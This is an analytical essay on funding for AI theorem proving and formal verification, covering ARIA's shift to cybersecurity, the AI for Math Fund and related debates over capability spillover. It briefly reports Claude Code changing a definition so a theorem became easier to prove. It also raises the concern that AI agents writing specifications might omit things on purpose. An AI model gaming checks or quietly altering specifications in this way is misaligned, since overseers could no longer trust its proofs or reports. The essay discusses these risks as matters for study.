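Ammann's thesis emphasises auditing specifications more than a plan for a better prover would. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proofs. People would therefore get tools for finding unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If these tools work, a small team could supervise a much larger group of agents. This is the hardest part of the plan to test, because a team doesn't know when it has missed a mistake in a specification.

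### Why cybersecurity came first

Dalrymple said he turned to software because researchers find out much sooner whether a program works than whether a change to a power grid does, and because he wanted people to be able to oversee AI agents that carry out long research tasks. His first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that now link parts of a power grid or an air-traffic control system.

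In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter to possible applicants, Ammann adds that defenders lose time installing fixes. She is particularly interested in verified components that protect the boundary of an existing network. A hospital could put one in front of its old equipment instead of replacing the equipment.

ARIA offered £20 million for this work. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes an eight-week cycle. Blue Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent Red Team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. Each Blue Team has a grant of about £2.5–3.5 million and typically two to four people. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so a team's computing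 could cost £1.6 million, or about half of a typical grant.

The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams work throughout, which should help it find weaknesses. But it has only a week per cycle to attack every team's system, while the hackers in DARPA's HACMS programme had six weeks for one small quadcopter. Surviving a week of attack is a useful but not very severe test of a component, unless AI tools let the Red Team work much faster.

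ARIA estimates that a robust solution to cyberattacks on software would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It cites an estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, and attributes 30–40% of the cost of attacks to software alone, excluding phishing and tampering with suppliers. That comes to £1.5–2 trillion, but preventing all of it would require secure software almost everywhere. A few verified components would prevent little of the damage, at least until many organisations installed them.

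Missing specifications also limit this work. According to ARIA, manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and people discover the ambiguities when two processors behave differently. Somebody has to resolve those ambiguities before a proof can cover the hardware.

### The change in terms of the model

Dalrymple's argument was mainly about k, the share of progress that would not happen without the funder. With the invented numbers used earlier (σ = 0.3, s = 1, τ + ρ = 0.1 and c = 2), six months of proving progress are worth 0.6 if the funder is responsible for all of it. If k is 0.5, the machine-learning grant is worth 0.3. If AI companies are faster than expected and k is only 0.1, it is worth 0.06.

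Over the same six months, tools that raise σ by one percentage point add 0.06, even if the companies make all the proving progress themselves. To match the proving grant, the tools would have to raise σ by five points if k were 0.5, but by only one point if k is 0.1. At that lower k, half a point is enough if the companies make twelve months of progress instead of six. Faster AI progress therefore made a grant for proving less valuable and a grant for specifications more valuable, which is the strongest case for ARIA's decision.

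The case has two weaknesses. First, some of the tools, such as faster checking, mostly speed up proving, so ARIA did not move all the money from Δ to σ. Second, the argument about k also applies to the tools themselves, because AI systems already write good specifications for small functions and companies may build their own tools for auditing larger ones. ARIA's contribution is probably greatest where companies have little to gain, for example in a common language for power grids and medical devices.

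The move to cybersecurity also gave up a larger possible benefit for one that is easier to reach. Suppose a working gatekeeper for very powerful AI would be worth 20 times as much as secure software, but people could reach only 1% of that benefit with existing specifications. Then σs is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 for the gatekeeper, compared with 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for secure software if its σ is 0.3. Someone who thought people could reach 2% would get 0.4 for the gatekeeper and would have kept the original plan.

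### Letting AI companies train on the toolkit

Dalrymple said ARIA would release the tools as open source so that AI companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. The first thesis had also promised open scaffolding, but to encourage adoption and let rivals check each other's proofs. Training frontier models was a new purpose. In ARIA's interview, he called the arrangement a "win-win" because models that are better at using the tools would make the tools more valuable.

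This leaves out a third effect, which is that the models may also become more capable in general. There are three reasons to expect τ, the transfer to general capability, to be higher here than for a specialised prover. The companies would be training their general models. Exercises such as verifying a firewall are also closer to ordinary programming than competition mathematics is. Finally, Dalrymple recommends the proof checker's feedback because it is harder to cheat than tests, which would make it a better reward for training any coding agent.

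Better coding agents could also raise ρ, the effect on the speed of AI research. Nobody has measured either effect for tools like these.

The more useful ARIA's toolkit is for training, the less transfer it takes to make the release harmful. Suppose the toolkit raises σ from 0.3 to 0.4 over six months of proving progress, which adds 0.6. Suppose also that companies make one extra month of proving progress by training on it. That month contributes 0.4 − 2(τ + ρ), so the release does more good than harm as long as τ + ρ is below 0.5. If training on the toolkit produces three extra months, the limit falls to 0.3.

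Companies already train on Lean and on verification benchmarks, so ARIA could plausibly argue that its exercises would mostly replace others and add little to general capability. But then they would add little to the models' proving skill either. Dalrymple expects the capabilities to arrive by default, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the toolkit could be "invaluable" to AI companies. The two claims fit together best if training on the toolkit mainly teaches models to use ARIA's own languages, which would help the people who use the tools without making the models much better at anything else.

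The decision is also hard to reconcile with the first thesis, in which Dalrymple wanted to keep AI systems that search for proofs inside one secure organisation. He was now offering companies material to train similar systems. If he was right that the companies would build them anyway, secrecy at one British organisation would have achieved little, which justifies abandoning the secrecy but not actively helping the companies.

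ARIA could keep most of the benefit at lower risk by choosing its exercises carefully. For example, it could plant mistakes in correct specifications and reward a model for finding them. A program could grade the answers, and the skill would help with auditing, where better provers help least. The training might still make models better at reviewing code, so some risk would remain.

### Open questions and early results

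Ammann lists several uncertainties in the new thesis. The first is how well alignment methods will keep working as AI systems improve, and whether people will still be able to steer frontier models through 2030. This matters even though a kernel checks the proofs, because AI agents will also help write the specifications and might leave something out on purpose.

She also asks how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other fields and who will maintain the tools after the programme ends in late 2027. Her list does not include how the toolkit will affect general AI capability, though the value of the open release may depend on this.

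Critics of guaranteed safe AI have reason to welcome the new direction. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had asked for a demonstration, broadly favours the kind of work on verified software that ARIA now funds. But a successful demonstration would not settle his dispute with the agenda's advocates, because he doubted that people could model the world well enough to control advanced AI, not that they could verify a firewall. The programme now does less to test whether people can build such models.

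The original applications have produced preparatory work. According to ARIA, a team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods. The team is now working with companies to build and test tools.

By mid-October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In early December it was still inviting more Blue Teams to apply. Teams that started on 1 September, as planned, would have finished their first eight-week cycle in late October, so by early December the Red Team could have completed only one round of attacks. ARIA's programme pages include no results from that round. The Red Team writes its reports for the Blue Teams and ARIA's staff, so outsiders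 will be able to judge the new bet only if ARIA publishes both the successful and the failed attacks.

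## Other funders' reasons for backing or avoiding AI mathematics

In March 2026, about three months after ARIA explained why it had stopped paying for machine learning, the trading firm XTX Markets and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy committed another $13.5 million to AI for mathematics. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because ARIA wants AI to be safe, while XTX mainly wants mathematicians to have better tools. Venture capitalists also fund this technology, to make a return on their money.

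### The AI for Math Fund

XTX and Renaissance Philanthropy launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million. Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, hoped that combining AI and mathematics would advance mathematics itself, the reasoning ability of AI systems and the production of verifiable code. The fund's organisers thus openly listed better AI reasoning as a benefit, although people worried about transfer consider it a drawback.

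Kalil's essay *Proof Positive* argues for more investment in AI tools for mathematics, partly for reasons of everyday safety: code that hackers can't break, sounder encryption, and better controls for cars and aircraft. It doesn't discuss AI systems that escape human control. Kalil thought AI still couldn't reason like a mathematician and that the tools he wanted were years away, but by July 2026 a general-purpose model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

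UCLA reports that 280 teams applied in the fund's first round and that 29 projects won a total of $18 million, about $620,000 each on average. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, money added in March 2026 brings the total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants and $3 million is for smaller grants and other field-building. Alex Gerko, who founded XTX, also gave $10 million in 2025 to two related projects. One hires professional reviewers for the Lean library mathlib, and the other is building an interface that lets mathematicians mix Lean with ordinary language.

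Some of the first grants have very different implications for AI risk. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* reports that the largest possible grant, $1 million, went to a team that wants to build proof assistants as flexible as language models but still strictly logical. Such a system would speed up proving in general. The University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025) describes a much smaller grant for using AI to prove the conjectures that arise when engineers check that software behaves as intended, which is close to what safety advocates want from theorem proving. MIT News reports that David Roe and Andrew Sutherland at MIT are connecting a large database of number theory to mathlib. That will help number theorists and probably make little difference to AI risk.

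Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* (2025) applies its own version of the counterfactual test. It says it supports projects that are less likely to happen otherwise, because no single university or company laboratory has a reason to do them. It also wants larger and better datasets for training AI models. Its 2026 rules require winners to make all their code, data and results freely available.

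These rules are good for mathematicians, but they make it harder to argue that the grants have no effect on capability. If no company would have paid for a dataset, the grant is responsible for whatever the dataset makes possible, and every AI company can train on it. In the illustrative model, if a funder selects projects with a high k, that k applies to the harms as well as the benefits.

### The dispute on LessWrong

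The launch announcement started an argument on LessWrong about whether people who worry about AI should want such a fund. The fund's defender argued that guaranteed safe AI depends on AI systems that are good at mathematics, as do many other approaches to alignment that don't simply refine companies' current methods. The defender accepted that mathematical AI has risks, but thought it a better investment than most work on general capabilities.

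When asked whether AI mathematics would also speed up the automation of AI research, the defender said it plausibly would, but that programming ability mattered more. This is probably right, since research agents spend most of their effort on code and experiments. That is a reason to worry about programming, but it doesn't make mathematics safer. It would justify the fund only if the same money would otherwise have gone to coding agents.

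The critics thought guaranteed safe AI was too speculative to count for much. Setting that aside, they thought the prize would draw mathematically talented people into capabilities work and appeal most to those who had thought least about the risks. But they conceded that the fund might have little effect beyond slightly hastening something that a company such as Google DeepMind would soon finish anyway.

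That concession weakens the complaint about talent. If DeepMind would have made the same progress, the people the fund attracts add little to AI capabilities. They may still be a loss to safety, because a mathematician who spends two years on a tool that a company then supersedes could have spent those years on alignment theory. The illustrative model omits this loss, which doesn't shrink when k is low. Its size depends on what the winners would have done instead, since alignment loses nothing from those who would have stayed in number theory.

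The defender also objected to the word "speculative", arguing that every new technology is speculative at first and that engineers already use related methods to make systems trustworthy. The defender then challenged the critics to name a less speculative plan for dealing with superintelligence. The alternatives the defender listed included hoping that everyone agrees to stop for good and hoping that AI will work out the answer for us.

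The point about existing practice is good, but it supports verified software, which is useful whether or not anyone can control a superintelligent system with proofs. The challenge to name a better plan is a weaker argument. Suppose guaranteed safe AI has a 5% chance of working and every other plan has a lower chance. It would be the best plan available, but a funder could still reasonably refuse to pay for provers if they made the underlying problem worse in the other 95% of cases.

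Near the end of the exchange, a critic suggested working on safety guarantees that people could plug AI capabilities into once those capabilities arrived. The defender replied that this was exactly the idea, but it first needed significant advances in AI. Both were partly right. Guaranteed safe AI did need much better provers, but AI companies built them without waiting for philanthropists, and ARIA's move from machine learning to tools for specifications is close to what the critic proposed.

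### What safety funders have paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, and theorem proving isn't one of them. The omission didn't rule out funding for theorem proving, because the funder expected to support some projects outside the list. It also explained that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well and was not meant to identify the most important ones.

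Open Philanthropy's detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives a better idea of why theorem proving might have been left out. The funder says that, wherever possible, thorough experiments are a better way to answer questions about today's language models than "doing math or theorizing". It makes an exception for questions that experiments can't settle. For example, if a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it, so researchers would need to estimate the danger from the model's internal structure. Open Philanthropy was especially keen to fund people with a strong theoretical background to work on that problem.

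The funder set a high bar for entirely new plans to align superintelligent systems because it thought such plans had failed to make clear progress and its staff might not have the expertise to tell which were useful. An applicant who proposed to make AI provably safe might well have faced this higher bar. These reasons concern how tractable the plans are and how well the staff can judge them, not whether better provers would speed up dangerous capabilities.

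Open Philanthropy has supported some related work. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* records a $100,000 grant, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, to a non-profit that studies how formal specifications could steer future AI models. The grant was for exploring ideas and drafting proposals. The same funder's grant for Resolution's work on oversight is up to 1,600 times as large.

One of the main safety funders now funds a great deal of AI mathematics, but mostly to use provers rather than develop them. This avoids most of the dual-use problem, though it may not be a deliberate policy. A funder can only choose among the organisations that apply or that it helps to create, and Resolution had a founder with long experience of the problem.

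ARIA has made a wider range of small bets. Besides its main programme, it is funding 15 "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million altogether. Many of the recipients in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* had already worked on the difficulties that critics of provable safety raise:

- Mike Dodds of Galois, who argued that most software has no specification, is building a large benchmark for software verification with a colleague.
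- Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is studying whether language models can write large expert systems based on logic. This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of moving knowledge out of neural networks and into code that people can verify.
- Francis Rhys Ward is trying to formalize the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows.
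- Alfred Harwood, who helped to find the flaw in the first proof about natural latents, has a grant for his group, Dovetail Research.

Other seeds cover hardware verification, singular learning theory and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of alignment. None of the 15 titles suggests work on a stronger general-purpose theorem prover.

The benchmarks probably carry the most capability risk. ARIA can use them to see which verification tasks AI systems are ready for, but developers also use them as targets. A large new benchmark could drive progress as fast as that on Verina, or supply training problems if it is public. The funder's motives are a poor guide to a grant's effect here, since York's grant, from a fund for mathematics, may do more for verified software and less for general capability than a benchmark from a funder of safe AI.

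AI companies have also become donors. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a programme run by the Simons Foundation, which had earlier helped to fund Lean. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) gives the programme's total funding as $15 million. It will pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can assess AI-assisted results, learn to use the tools and agree on standards. OpenAI hopes they will examine the results it had published shortly before. Little of this money will make provers stronger, but it should help mathematicians keep up with the provers' output.

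### Two small requests for money

In 2026 a master's student in Bonn asked donors for $5,000 to live on for six months while training 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians to write proofs in Lean. The student argued that mathematical AI needs formal proofs as training data, that hardly any exist beyond undergraduate level, and that AI systems can't generate good ones for graduate mathematics. The student also argued that more proofs would lead to mathematical AI that people could trust with automated decisions in finance, engineering and science.

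The student asked for feedback on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader couldn't see why adding people to mathlib would help with AI safety. The reader thought the plan addressed the risk of AI being stupid instead of the more serious risk of AI being clever, and asked what an AI system that produced Lean proofs would be used for. The reader also said that companies such as Axiom and Harmonic were already doing this kind of work, and didn't see why it needed charitable money. The reader accepted that Lean might help to reduce the risks somehow, but thought the student hadn't made the case.

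The question about use is the most damaging. The student proposed to produce training data, which would improve provers if it had any effect, but named no safety problem that a better prover would solve. The objection about companies is also sound, and the existence of mathematics donors strengthens it. At about the same time, the AI for Math Fund was offering students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks with one of its winning teams. A safety donor would have been funding work for which others were already paying several times as much.

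The claim about graduate mathematics also became outdated within months. By the autumn, AI systems could prove most of the advanced tasks in AutoformBench and had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. A few dozen people writing proofs by hand could add very little to that, but they could learn to find mistranslated statements, like those in the *Annals* collection, a skill that is still scarce. A course that taught mathematicians this skill would have had a much better safety case than one that taught them to write more proofs.

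A second request, on the funding site Manifund, better explains how the work would be used. Its author wants to formalize the theory of AI safety in Lean, so that researchers can state their conjectures precisely and later use a lot of AI computing power to solve them. This would supply the definitions that lunatic_at_large found missing in 2024. The author acknowledges that Claude Code had sometimes changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and that using Lean somewhere in the process doesn't guarantee good work. The author therefore sees most value in having people write the statements themselves when these are short compared with their proofs.

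Both requests would pay for more Lean code, but in the illustrative model the first mainly adds to the progress of provers (Δ), while the second raises the share of the benefit that people can reach with existing specifications (σ).

### Donors, investors and the counterfactual share

Formal methods companies have begun to attract tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital. A single $100 million investment would be more than three times the total committed to the AI for Math Fund and 100 times its largest grant. The large AI companies also fund mathematical research from their own budgets.

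Kumar tried to estimate how much of the money goes to tools that could turn AI's mathematical ability into safety. In May 2026 he named four organisations and put the total investment in them at about $105 million to $145 million. They were ARIA; Theorem, a verification company; Fulcrum, which works on getting useful results out of models; and Convergent, which was setting up a group to generate specifications.

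A language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, produced the estimate, so its details deserve little trust. The firmest part is the $79 million for Safeguarded AI, which matches ARIA's £59 million budget. That leaves between $26 million and $66 million for the other three organisations, a range so wide that their funding is effectively unknown. The total also became outdated quickly, because the grant to Resolution alone could exceed it.

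Kumar drew attention to the total because he thought it was tiny. He expected philanthropists to have between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to give away before long, and he thought capable people and institutions were scarcer than money. If he was right, a funder shouldn't judge a grant by its size relative to venture capital. A small grant that persuades a good mathematician to work on specifications may achieve more than a large one that adds to an established team's budget.

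A fund's counterfactual share of progress depends on what would have happened to each project without its money, so a fund that supplies 5% of the money for a technology isn't necessarily responsible for 5% of the progress. Suppose a grant pays for a new prover. Without the grant, there is a 90% chance that a company would produce an equivalent one six months later, and a 10% chance that nobody would for two years. On average, the grant brings the prover forward by 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 7.8 months. For a library of definitions that companies have little use for, the chances might be reversed, and the grant would bring it forward by an average of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 24 = 22.2 months.

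These probabilities are invented, but they show why a donor can matter a lot in a field full of investors. Venture capital lowers a donor's counterfactual share most for products a company can sell, such as a strong prover or a service that verifies customers' code. It lowers that share much less for shared definitions, audits of formal statements or a theory of oversight. Grant timelines are another problem for donors who fund provers. The AI for Math Fund's 2026 grants last one to two years, and applicants had to submit initial proposals in March for a decision due in August. A team trying to improve on the best prover available in March could easily have fallen behind general-purpose models before its money arrived.

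The AI for Math Fund turned down about 250 of the 280 teams in its first round. It could estimate its counterfactual share if somebody checked in 2027 which of those projects had gone ahead anyway, or had become pointless because a company had done the same thing. If, for example, 30 of the 50 best rejected projects had found other money or somebody else had done equivalent work, that would suggest a counterfactual share of about 0.4 for similar projects. The share for the winners would probably be lower, because they were presumably stronger and would have found other money more easily. The check would be most useful if it counted provers, datasets and software verification separately, since a donor's effects on safety and on capability are likely to differ most in those categories.
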